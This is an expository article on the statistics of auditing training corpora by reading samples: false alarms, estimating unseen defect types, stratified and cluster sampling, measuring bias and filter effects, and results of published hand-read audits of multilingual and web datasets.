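Reading an entire corpus does not guarantee finding a rare defect, because reviewers can miss bad documents they read. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity has a 20% chance of missing the only bad document in a corpus, even after reading all of it. If there were 1,000 bad documents, the same reviewer would almost certainly find some but miss about 200.

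Wrongly flagging good documents can be worse than missing bad ones. Suppose the same reviewer wrongly flags only one good document in 10,000. In the sample of 3.75 million, they would flag about three bad documents and 375 good ones, so more than 99% of their flags would be wrong.

James Smith, a professor of decision analysis, faced the medical version of this problem when his newborn daughter Casey tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test was new, and none of the about 13,000 babies tested before her had been positive. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows how much Casey's chance of having the disorder depended on the false-alarm rate, falling from 100% if there were no false alarms to 4.9% if the rate was one in 13,000.

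The rule of three gives an upper limit of three false alarms in 13,000, which would put Casey's chance of having the disease at only 1.7%. Smith and colleagues instead combined the 13,000 clean results with what the test's developers knew about it, and got 5.3%. Winkler and colleagues concluded from this that a cautious limit for one quantity can make another look reassuringly small, which also applies to data audits. In this case, a pessimistic estimate of the test's false alarm rate made the disease seem less likely. Follow-up tests found that Casey was healthy.

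The follow-up tests also suggest a remedy, which is to recheck every alarm. Meletis and colleagues note that calculations of this kind usually assume no false alarms, because vets investigate each positive until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. Rechecking adds little work for documents, since rereading 378 flagged pages takes about 12 hours, compared with 57 working years for the sample that produced them. USDA APHIS cautions that a stricter procedure will also dismiss some real cases, so the formula must use the sensitivity of the whole process, including the recheck.

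If no one rechecks the positive results, the sample has to be big enough for real cases to stand out from the false alarms. Stevenson and Sergeant give an example with a disease that affects 5% of herds and a test that catches 90% of infected ones. If the test never raises a false alarm, 65 herds are enough. If it wrongly flags 2% of healthy herds, the vet needs 221, and should conclude that the disease is present only if eight or more test positive.

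This approach fails for very rare defects. If the reviewer with one false alarm in 10,000 read all billion documents, they would raise about 100,000 false alarms, give or take 600 by chance, along with 800 correct ones. The total of 100,800 would be barely distinguishable from the total that a clean corpus might produce, and even that slight distinction requires knowing the reviewer's false-alarm rate almost exactly.

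False alarms also distort estimates, but the correction is easy for common defects. Sergeant's formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of items flagged, then divides by the sensitivity (the share of real defects caught) minus the false-alarm rate. If reviewers flag 3% of a sample as spam, catch 80% of real spam and wrongly flag 1% of good pages, the true rate is about 2.5%. When the defect is much rarer than the false alarms, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and can give a negative estimate.

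### Defects nobody thought to look for

Every calculation so far starts from a known defect. A reviewer may also want to know how much is wrong with the corpus that they haven't thought of. A random sample contains some information about this.

The method goes back to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random documents without a checklist, writes down what is wrong with each, and sorts the notes into kinds. "Nothing wrong" counts as a kind too. Some kinds turn up many times, such as spam or garbled text. Twelve kinds of defect turn up exactly once: one page is a list of stolen passwords, another a recipe whose quantities have all vanished, and so on. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance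 that the next document is of a kind not yet seen is:

- kinds seen exactly once ÷ items in the sample = 12 ÷ 300 = 4%

This works because any document in the sample can be treated as if it had arrived last. It would then be of an unseen kind only if none of the other 299 documents shared its kind, that is, if its kind appears exactly once in the sample. This is true of 12 of the 300 documents, so the estimated chance that the next document is of an unseen kind is 12 in 300, or 4%. Strictly, this estimates the chance after 299 documents rather than 300, so it is slightly too high on average, but by at most a third of a percentage point.

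In a corpus of a billion documents, 4% is 40 million with a kind of defect the reviewer has not yet seen. This is a good reason not to treat a checklist written after reviewing 300 documents as complete.

The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n to 0.62/n. With 300 items, that corresponds to an error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The error here is probably much smaller, since most of the 300 documents belong to kinds that the reviewer has seen repeatedly, but it would still be unwise to rely on the difference between 3% and 5%.

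The 4% estimate also covers all unseen kinds of defect together. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, results of this type do not give the probability of any one kind. The 4% could consist of twenty kinds or thousands, some trivial and some serious. If the 1,000 bad documents in the billion are all of one unseen kind, they contribute 0.0001 of a percentage point, and the estimate would not reveal them.

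The reviewer also cannot extrapolate very far. A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new kinds a further batch of items will contain. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it performs well when the new batch is no larger than the original sample, but can become unstable beyond that. A reviewer who has read 300 documents can therefore predict how many new kinds the next 300 will contain, but not how many the remaining billion will.

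The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the pages. A reviewer who uses only "fine", "spam" and "other" will probably see each kind many times and get an estimate of zero, while one who treats every flawed page as its own kind will get a high estimate. This difference comes from the sorting rather than the corpus, so the reviewer should define the kinds before counting them. The reviewer also has to be able to recognize the defects. A fluent page of false medical advice may end up under "fine", where it will never count as a kind seen once.

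The mathematics assumes independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states explicitly for its version of the estimate. Three hundred consecutive rows from one website are not independent draws from the whole corpus. The pages might be so alike that no kind appears only once, and the estimate would then be zero regardless of what the rest of the corpus contained. A random sample of July's crawl doesn't meet the assumption for August's crawl either if the crawler has moved on to different sites, because the distribution has changed.

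## Sampling designs, and what a sample can show about bias

The formulas for rare defects assume that every item had the same known chance of selection. Reviewers often draw samples in other ways, sometimes because it is easier and sometimes because a plain random sample would contain too little of what they want to study. How far they can generalise depends mostly on whether they know each item's chance of selection.

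### Convenience, random and sequential samples

A convenience sample, such as the first 1,000 rows of a file, can prove that a defect exists. If those rows include a list of stolen passwords, the corpus contains stolen passwords. But the other rows had no chance of being selected, so the reviewer can estimate how common the defect is only by assuming that they are similar to the sampled rows.

To draw a uniform random sample, a program numbers the items and picks numbers at random. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *POSEIDON*, used this method to check a collection of 97,659 training tasks for scientific AI agents. Software had written and verified the tasks. Three PhD researchers then reviewed 600 of them, and 95.5% were approved by all three. The 95% interval for the share that would not get all three approvals is about 3.1% to 6.5%, or roughly 3,000 to 6,300 tasks in the whole collection.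 The sample gives a good estimate of overall quality but less information about any one of the ten disciplines covered. If a discipline supplied 2% of the tasks, only about 12 of the 600 would come from it.

Random selection from a huge file can be slow, because the program may first have to list or shuffle everything in it. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) count frequent phrases in a sample to estimate how much of a Chinese corpus falls into categories such as adult content and gambling. They tested a "streaming" sampler that reads from the start of the data and stops when it has enough. On Chinese pages from Common Crawl, it took 77 seconds, while a random sample of the same size took 1,732. The error in the category shares was about the same (2.57% for streaming and 2.65% for random).

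A streaming sample of this kind is still a convenience sample. It probably worked because neighbouring pages in the crawl came from unrelated websites. Zhang and colleagues report the comparison for one corpus at one sample size, so it is weak evidence that streaming would work on a corpus sorted by website or quality score.

A systematic sample is safer and almost as simple. The reviewer picks a random starting point among the first 1,000 rows and then takes every thousandth row, which gives each row a one in 1,000 chance of being selected. In a file sorted by website, this also spreads the sample across many sites. The method fails if the file has a pattern that repeats at a matching interval. For example, if every site contributes exactly 100 pages, starting with its home page, the sample will consist entirely of home pages or contain none.

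Reservoir sampling avoids that problem. To draw 1,000 items, a program keeps the first 1,000 it reads. It then accepts each later item, number i, with probability 1,000/i, and each accepted item replaces a randomly chosen one of the 1,000 already held. Every item in the file has the same chance of ending up in the sample. The program has to read the whole file, but only once, and it doesn't need to know the file's length in advance.

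### Stratified samples and weighting

A reviewer who draws a stratified sample has to decide how many items to draw from each group. Suppose a corpus has 900,000 documents in English, 90,000 in Spanish and 10,000 in Welsh, and the reviewer can read 1,200. Spam makes up 2% of the English documents, 10% of the Spanish and 50% of the Welsh, though the reviewer doesn't know this yet.

| Allocation | English | Spanish | Welsh | Margin for the whole corpus | Margin for Welsh |
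|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,080 | 108 | 12 | ±1.0 points | ±28 points |
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 400 | ±1.3 points | ±5 points |
| Minimum of 200 per language | 800 | 200 | 200 | ±1.0 points | ±7 points |

Proportional allocation guarantees that the sample has the same language mix as the corpus, but 12 documents reveal very little about Welsh. Equal allocation fixes that but makes the figure for the whole corpus less precise, because English makes up 90% of the corpus and only a third of the sample. The minimum works best here because it is as precise as proportional allocation for the whole corpus and four times as precise for Welsh.

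A small minimum is often enough. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, so ten documents from each would make 18,680, which would take about 570 hours to read if they were as long as the average Slovak document. Ten documents would be plenty to notice that 90% of a language's data is really in a related language, if the reader can tell the two apart. A proportional sample of the same size would probably include nothing from a language with 10,000 documents.

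Unequal samples do need a correction. With equal allocation, the reviewer should find about 8 spam documents in English, 40 in Spanish and 200 in Welsh. That is 248 out of 1,200, or 21%, which is far too high for the corpus because the sample has so much Welsh in it. The remedy is to weight each document by the inverse of its chance of selection. An English document had a chance of 400 in 900,000, or one in 2,250, so each one in the sample stands for 2,250 in the corpus. A Spanish document stands for 225 and a Welsh one for 25:

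- estimated spam documents = (8 × 2,250) + (40 × 225) + (200 × 25) = 32,000

This is 3.2% of the corpus, which is the true rate. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method, now called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, in 1952. It works because an item with a one in 2,250 chance of selection counts as 2,250 items when it is selected and as zero otherwise, so it counts as one on average over many samples. The estimate from any single sample can still be inaccurate, since one more English spam page would raise it by 2,250 documents.

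Weighting can't repair a convenience sample. A row that the reviewer was never going to read had a selection chance of zero, so it can't be weighted by the inverse of that chance. A reviewer could reweight the first 1,000 rows so that English, Spanish and Welsh have their correct shares. This would fix the language mix, but it assumes that the first English rows resemble the other English rows, which the reviewer can't check from the sample.

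*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of weighting. It studied African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak, in 12 training corpora. A classifier gave each text a probability of being AAL, and three AAL speakers then judged 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. The researchers deliberately chose more texts with high probabilities, so texts scored between 50% and 60% made up only 10% of the sample, although they were 70% of the C4 texts scored above 50%.

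The annotators saw features of AAL in 45% of the texts in that lowest band, but in only 23% of the texts the classifier scored at 90% or more. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and the names of rappers. A simple average over the sample would put the share of texts containing AAL at about 34%. Weighting each band by its size in the corpus, as Deas and colleagues did for their overall estimates, raises it to 42%.

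### Clusters

Opening 50 websites and reading 20 pages on each is easier than opening 1,000. This is a cluster sample, and its weakness is that pages on the same site tend to be alike, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of documents sampled from each site, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two documents on the same site. ρ is 0 if documents on the same site are no more alike than documents from different sites, and 1 if a site's documents either all have the defect or all lack it. In the formula, each document contributes one unit of uncertainty, plus ρ of a unit for each of the m − 1 other documents sampled from its site.

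With 20 documents from each of 50 sites and a within-site correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 documents are therefore equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208, independent ones. If 20% of them are spam, the margin of error is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 independent documents. Taking five documents from each of 200 sites would be equivalent to 556 independent ones. Reading more pages from the original 50 sites hardly helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250, however many pages are read.

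The correlation depends on the defect as well as the site. It is probably close to zero for spelling mistakes and close to one for machine-generated content farms. When it is close to one, 1,000 documents from 50 sites provide about as much information as 50 documents drawn independently.

Clustering can also make very large samples less precise. Four of the corpora that Deas and colleagues studied were too big to scan, so they took about 250 gigabytes of whole files from each, choosing the files by a scrambled version of their web addresses. For FineWeb, the English predecessor of FineWeb2, this produced 38 million documents. The classifier labelled 0.03% of them as AAL, with a 99% interval of plus or minus 0.005 percentage points. If they had drawn 38 million documents one by one, the interval would have been about seven times narrower. The design effect is the square of that ratio, roughly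 50, so the sample was about as precise as one of 750,000 independently drawn documents.

The way reviewers choose sites also affects each page's chance of being read. If every site is equally likely to be chosen and the reviewer reads 20 pages on each one chosen, a page on a 20-page site is certain to be read once its site is chosen, while a page on a million-page site has a one in 50,000 chance. The reviewer can correct for this by weighting, or can choose sites with probability proportional to their number of pages, which gives every page the same overall chance.

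### Targeted samples

A reviewer usually finds more defects per hour of reading in a targeted sample than in a random one, and can also estimate the precision of the signal that marked the items as suspicious. The reviewer can't estimate recall or prevalence from a targeted sample, because items without the signal could not be selected.

Adding a random sample of the unflagged items solves this in principle, but a defect that is rare among those items is as hard to measure as any other rare defect. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 documents out of a million. A reviewer reads 500 flagged documents and finds 300 bad ones, which implies 6,000 among everything flagged. The reviewer also reads 500 of the 990,000 unflagged documents and finds one bad one, which implies 1,980 among everything unflagged. The estimated total is 7,980, and the filter's estimated recall is 75%. If the reviewer had found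 no bad documents in the unflagged sample, the estimate would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 60%.

A targeted sample can also mislead a reviewer who assumes the highest classifier scores are the most reliable. Previous researchers often counted a text as AAL only if the classifier scored it at 80% or more, yet the annotators saw fewer AAL features in those texts than in lower-scoring ones.

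### A group's share of the corpus

"Bias" in a corpus can mean that a group is underrepresented, that the items about it are worse or more hostile, or that it appears mainly alongside certain content.

Share is the easiest of these to measure, at least for large groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that 51.3% of a random sample of 175,000 C4 pages were hosted in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, despite their tens of millions of English speakers. The sampling error in the 51.3% figure is about 0.2 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how well hosting location reflects where a page comes from, since an Indian website may well be on an American server.

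Small groups are harder to study with a random sample. The classifier labels 0.07% of C4 as AAL, so 1,000 random documents would have about an even chance of including none. Deas and colleagues therefore relied on the classifier for their main figures, which range from 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, excluding a corpus restricted to educational pages. These figures count every document the classifier flagged, but in C4 the annotators saw AAL in fewer than half of the higher-scoring flagged documents, and nobody knows how much AAL the classifier misses.

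Even if we knew the exact share of AAL in a corpus, we would need a benchmark to judge whether it was too low. Deas and colleagues compare their estimates with US demographics and conclude that every corpus under-represents AAL. The gap is wide enough that they are very probably right, but it is hard to say what the correct share would be, because not every African American speaks AAL and many who speak it write differently online.

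### Differences in quality or tone

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether documents about a group that makes up 1% of the corpus are insulting more often than documents about other people. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten documents about the group. If three of them are insulting, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 7% to 65%, which is too wide for a useful comparison.

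For a margin of e, the number of documents needed is:

- n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

The margin is widest when the rate p is one half. With p at 0.5, a margin e of five percentage points requires 385 documents. A random sample would need 38,500 documents to include that many about the group, which would take almost 1,200 hours to read at the average Slovak length. A stratified sample needs 385 from each group, or about 12 hours of reading per group. The margin for the difference between two groups' rates is wider than for either rate, at about seven points.

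But the reviewer has to know which documents are about the group before drawing the sample. They find these documents with a word list or a classifier, which may miss documents that refer to the group in other ways. If insulting pages use a slur that isn't on the list, the sample will make the group's treatment look better than it is.

Dodge and colleagues scanned all of C4 for one such difference, counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". For "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model descended from T5, which Google had trained on C4, showed a bias in the same direction, though Dodge and colleagues note that they hadn't shown the corpus caused it.

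A sample of about 590 independent words for each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this 7.5-point gap. That is feasible, but words in the same paragraph aren't independent, so a reviewer would need more. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a convenience sample from a single news site could have given the wrong answer. Reading the sampled text would also help a reviewer distinguish hostility towards Arabs from sober reporting about a war, which a word count can't do.

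People disagree about quality and tone, however, and a larger sample doesn't make them agree. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a language model to produce. They agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, and about appropriateness only slightly more often. Three other AAL speakers might have produced quite different percentages from the same texts.

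### Ties between a group and particular content

A corpus can contain many good documents about a group but show that group in only a few settings. In C4, about 12% of the texts the classifier labelled AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a problem because lyrics don't represent how AAL speakers talk, or how they would talk to a chatbot. A reviewer reading 385 AAL texts would see about 46 of these and probably notice the overlap if they recognised the songs.

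An association between a group and rare content is much harder to detect. If a group appears in 1% of documents, a type of crime also appears in 1%, and the two are unrelated, they will appear together in about one document in 10,000. Suppose the true figure is two in 10,000, twice what chance would produce. A random sample of 1,000 documents would probably contain no examples, and a reviewer would need a sample of half a million to find about 100.

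Analysts therefore usually count such pairs with a full scan. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than if they were unrelated. In the example, it is log₂ 2, or 1. A sample is still useful for checking what the matches mean, since a document could mention the group and the crime in unrelated paragraphs.

### What filters removed

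No sample of a finished corpus, however well designed, can include documents that the corpus's builders filtered out. A reviewer who finds little AAL in C4 can't tell from C4 alone whether the crawler never reached it or a filter deleted it.

Dodge and colleagues could investigate this because they had rebuilt C4 in several versions. One version skipped only the blocklist that the C4 team had used to remove hateful and toxic language and sexual content. That version has 395 million documents and the finished corpus has 365 million, so the blocklist removed about 8% of documents. It removed 21% of the tokens, because the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept. This makes sense, since a long document has more chances to contain a banned word.

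Researchers drew a random sample of 100,000 documents that a blocklist had removed from a dataset, and had a program sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations. When they read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or not sexual. With so few documents, these percentages could easily be wrong by more than ten points, but they are high enough to show that the list removed a good deal of harmless text.

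The same study compared dialects, using the AAL classifier that Deas and colleagues later tested. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply a similar rate for AAL, 37%. The contrast is too large to dismiss, although some of the removed documents were probably lists of explicit rap songs that the classifier had mistaken for AAL.

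Even without the blocklist, the classifier labelled only 0.11% of documents as AAL, compared with 0.07% in the finished corpus. Most of the shortage of AAL in C4 must therefore come from earlier stages, such as the crawl, or from the classifier's own misses. C4's other filters had already cut 1.1 billion English documents to 395 million, and Dodge and colleagues didn't examine what those filters removed.

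More recent studies have run published filters on raw web pages and recorded what each would delete. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the difference probably comes from the list's sexual terms, because the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor.

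Filters for general quality had much larger effects, in the opposite direction. One that favours pages resembling links popular on Reddit removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. Someone who looked only at the blocklist would conclude that filtering mainly removes mentions of women, but a corpus that used both filters could lose a larger share of its mentions of men. The pattern for dialect was more consistent. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 automated filters scored AAL texts lower than texts in White mainstream English. How much AAL a corpus would lose depends on where its builders set the cutoff.

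Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, report far higher rates. They found that the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. But they calculated these rates among 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the blocklist would remove far less than half of all such sentences from a corpus. Their figure of 99.3% for Central Americans calls for even more caution, because the study included regions with as few as 50 sentences and its intervals treat sentences as independent. If many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, the design effect could make the intervals much too narrow.

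Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and their main text describes no weighting to correct for this. The effect could be large. Suppose people would keep 95% of the disputed sentences and 50% of the undisputed ones. If disputed sentences made up 85% of the sample but only 40% of everything the filters flagged, people would keep 88% of the sample but only 68% of everything flagged. The students' judgements are good evidence that filters delete text people would keep, but 88.5% shouldn't be read as a rate for the web.

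A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by having people read a random sample of what each filter rejects, and by saving that sample along with the number rejected. Outsiders have to reconstruct what was rejected, and they need the filter to do it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data and found that most developers hadn't released the code needed to reproduce their filtering.

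A sample of rejected documents can't include material that the crawler never collected. To find such gaps, a reviewer has to start from something outside the corpus, such as a list of a country's newspapers, and check how many of those newspapers the corpus includes.

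## What audits based on hand-read samples have found

Most published audits in which people read a sample check whether the text is in the language on its label and whether it is usable. In many smaller languages, very little of the text passes.

### Corpora with little or no usable text

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) examined 205 corpora from five public datasets, each corpus covering one language or language pair. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4 (a multilingual relative of C4), contain ordinary web text. The other three, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, contain sentences paired with translations, for training translation systems. The team drew 100 random lines from each corpus, or fewer if the corpus was smaller. Fifty-one volunteers judged about 21,000 lines in all, with one volunteer judging each line.

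The volunteers marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. A hundred lines of clean English took less than two minutes, while good text in a language the volunteer didn't know could take two hours. Kreutzer and colleagues asked the volunteers to forgive small mistakes, so the results probably overstate the quality of the corpora.

Of the 205 corpora, 87 had fewer than 50% correct lines. In 15 of those, none of the sampled lines were correct, though a sample of 100 lines can show only that less than about 3% of a corpus is correct. Much of the Shona in mC4 was really Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. WikiMatrix often paired sentences that looked alike but stated different facts. For example, one English sentence named the prime minister of the UK, and its Dutch "translation" named the prime minister of the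 Netherlands.

In choosing the 205 corpora, Kreutzer and colleagues favoured the smallest languages and those for which they could find speakers, so 87 in 205 is not an estimate for multilingual corpora in general.

Few people had noticed these failures, partly because a few large languages dominate any random sample of the whole dataset. The mC4 corpora in the audit averaged 72% correct lines when each language counted equally, but 93% when languages were weighted by size. More than 63% of all mC4 sentences are in eight large languages, all of near-perfect quality. Someone who read 100 sentences drawn at random from the whole of mC4 would find about seven bad ones and might reasonably be satisfied. The team found the failures because it sampled each language separately.

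The share of correct lines also seems to be related to how well a trained model performs. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared this share with the performance of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data, and found a correlation of 0.44. Performance correlated more strongly with the amount of data (0.66) and most strongly with the estimated number of good sentences (0.73), which combines the two measures.

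### One language in detail

Five years later, *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) applied the same method to Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 random examples from each of 20 sets of text.

The translation dataset NLLB lists 8.7 million Lombard–English sentence pairs. One of the 100 pairs sampled was usable. The 95% interval for the usable share runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the dataset could contain between about 2,000 and 475,000 usable Lombard–English pairs. The sample is enough to establish that this corpus is unfit for training as it stands, but too small to determine whether it is worth cleaning.

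In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) report an audit of their own multilingual web corpus of the same name, which contains 30 trillion tokens. Native or fluent speakers read random documents in 23 of its nearly 200 languages, averaging 348 documents per language. In most of the 23, almost every document was in the right language. The exceptions were Bosnian, where 66% to 75% of documents were in another language (mostly Serbian), and Asturian, where 19% to 31% were in another language.

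Lombard was not among the 23 languages the builders checked. Signoroni and Rychlý found that only 12% of their HPLT sample was correct Lombard, and that much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. Good results for the 23 languages are therefore weak evidence about the others, especially since the builders checked languages they had readers for. Those languages are probably also the ones that language classifiers handle best.

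In CulturaX, another web corpus, the Lombard label was right, but 93% of the sample was boilerplate, almost all of it bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stops. This percentage depends partly on the sample size, because Signoroni and Rychlý counted the first article from each template as correct and later ones as boilerplate. A smaller sample of the same corpus would tend to have a lower percentage of boilerplate.

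The stubs are part of a wider problem with Wikipedia. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran automatic filters over every non-English edition because they considered it infeasible to have native speakers judge some 65 million articles in more than 340 languages. Their study is therefore a full scan rather than an audit of hand-read samples. The filters removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, mostly because they deleted short articles that were nearly identical to one another. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only a word meaning "reference".

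A reader who opened 20 random Yoruba articles would very probably have noticed the copies, but only a program could count them across hundreds of editions. Programs are less useful for finding clumsy machine translation, which Tatariya and colleagues note is hard to deal with without human evaluation.

### Twenty documents per language

A much smaller sample can be useful if the decision is simple. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes how two researchers checked a web corpus in 498 languages, most of which they didn't speak. They read 20 documents in each language, roughly 10,000 in total, to decide whether to keep, filter or drop that language. They divided the work partly by which scripts each of them could read. When they didn't recognise a language, they searched the web for a few of its sentences and looked for clues on the websites where those appeared.

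The audit changed the corpus a good deal:

- Kudugunta and colleagues dropped 79 languages, which left 419.
- They found five datasets in the wrong language, and renamed them or merged them into the right ones.
- They asked speakers of the same or related languages about six suspicious cases, and discarded some of those.
- They repaired the virama, a sign in many South and Southeast Asian scripts that had become detached from its letter. The reviewers had noted the fault in eight languages, but the repair covered 40.
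- They wrote a list of phrases typical of Chinese pornography and deleted every Chinese document that contained one. This removed 17% of the Chinese documents and 56% of the data by file size.

The last two items show how reading a few documents can lead to the correction of millions. If 17% of the Chinese documents were pornographic, a random sample of 20 had a 98% chance of including at least one. Once the reviewers knew of the problem, they could use a program to search all the documents for it.

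The auditors also noted that 141 of the 498 languages contained a significant amount of Bible text. A reviewer has to count documents to find an imbalance like this, but a sample of 20 is enough when half of a language's documents come from one book.

A sample of 20 documents is less reliable for borderline languages. The rule was to leave out a language if most of its text was noise. If 60% of a language's documents are noise, a random sample of 20 has a 24% chance of containing 10 or fewer noisy ones, and a reviewer who simply counted would then keep the language. If 40% are noise, the sample has a 13% chance of containing 11 or more noisy documents, and the same reviewer would drop the language. Kudugunta and colleagues kept languages that merely looked noisy and published their notes on each one, so users can see which were doubtful.

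*GlotCC* (2024) audited 653 languages in its corpus of minority languages, using clues such as language codes in web addresses, flags and contact details. On average, 93% of the sentences labeled as a given language were in that language, and for at least half of the languages the figure was 100%. The audit left out languages that the auditors couldn't identify. Their text seems more likely than most to be mislabeled, so the true average is probably lower.

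### Do reviewers need to know the language, and do they agree?

Kreutzer and colleagues argue that people can spot serious problems in languages they don't speak. To test this, they had non-speakers relabel some of the text that speakers had labeled. For OSCAR, the two groups gave the same label 98% of the time. For CCAligned, they agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time on average, ranging from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara. When they chose among all six detailed categories, agreement fell. The paper reports an average of 66%, but the ten languages it lists average 54%.

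The difference between the datasets makes sense because OSCAR reviewers only had to judge whether a line was real text in the right language, which a web search can often settle. CCAligned reviewers also had to judge whether a translation was right.

These percentages look better than they are because they don't account for chance agreement. In the average CCAligned corpus, 71% of the lines were bad, so a volunteer who marked every line as bad without reading it would have agreed with a perfect reviewer about 71% of the time. The 79% figure is a modest improvement on that. The test supports the narrower claim that a non-speaker can recognise a corpus made up of mostly bad lines.

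No two speakers judged the same lines in that audit, so it doesn't show how often speakers agree. In HPLT 3.0, annotators sometimes disagreed widely. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the text as "unnatural", and another marked 1%. The category included lists of search terms and obvious machine translation. Oepen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 24% to 30% for unnatural Czech text, which contains neither annotator's figure. The interval accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled.

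Repeated audits of the same corpus can also give different results. Signoroni and Rychlý found 25% of the Lombard–English pairs in WikiMatrix usable, while Kreutzer and colleagues had found 12%. Two random samples of 100 pairs would differ by that much only a few times in a hundred, so the reviewers probably applied different standards. Either figure would still lead to the same decision about the corpus.

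In the Lombard audit, Signoroni and Rychlý read 100 pairs from Piötòst, a small, hand-cleaned version of the Lombard–Italian part of WikiMatrix, and found that 11 were still wrong. A person had supposedly validated all of these pairs, so either the first review missed a fair number of errors or the two reviews disagreed about what counted as an error.

### Three reviewers for each item

In two audits from 2026, three people judged every item to try to reduce this uncertainty. The first covered 600 scientific training tasks from POSEIDON and found 95.5% of them valid.

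Zhang and colleagues gave each POSEIDON task to at least one reviewer from the relevant field and hid the verdict of the software that had already approved it. The reviewers judged seven criteria, including whether the science made sense and whether the grading script would reject a wrong answer. A rating of "uncertain" did not count as a pass. The reviewers discussed disagreements only after everyone had recorded a decision, and a senior reviewer settled any that remained. The 27 tasks that didn't pass either failed at least one criterion or couldn't be verified.

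The procedure is careful, but the description of the audit omits how often the three reviewers agreed before they talked, which would have shown how difficult the tasks were to judge. The sample was also stratified, with at least ten tasks for every combination of discipline and task type. With ten disciplines and four task types, those minimums could account for up to 400 of the 600 places, so small disciplines were probably overrepresented. The description doesn't mention any weighting to correct for this, so the rate for the whole collection may differ slightly from 95.5%.

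The second audit did measure agreement. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code for website owners to feed to AI companies' crawlers. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and set aside 29 that they couldn't classify as text or code. They drew 322 of the remaining 1,971 at random, in proportion to the amounts of text and code. They had calculated that 322 would give a margin of error of five percentage points.

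Three members of the team read each document and looked for four defects: a programming function that doesn't exist, misuse of a real one, a false statement of fact, and broken logic. A majority of the readers found at least one defect in 219 documents (68.0%). The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text. Agreement among the readers was very high, with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions agreed much less with the human labels, with kappas from 0.16 to 0.57.

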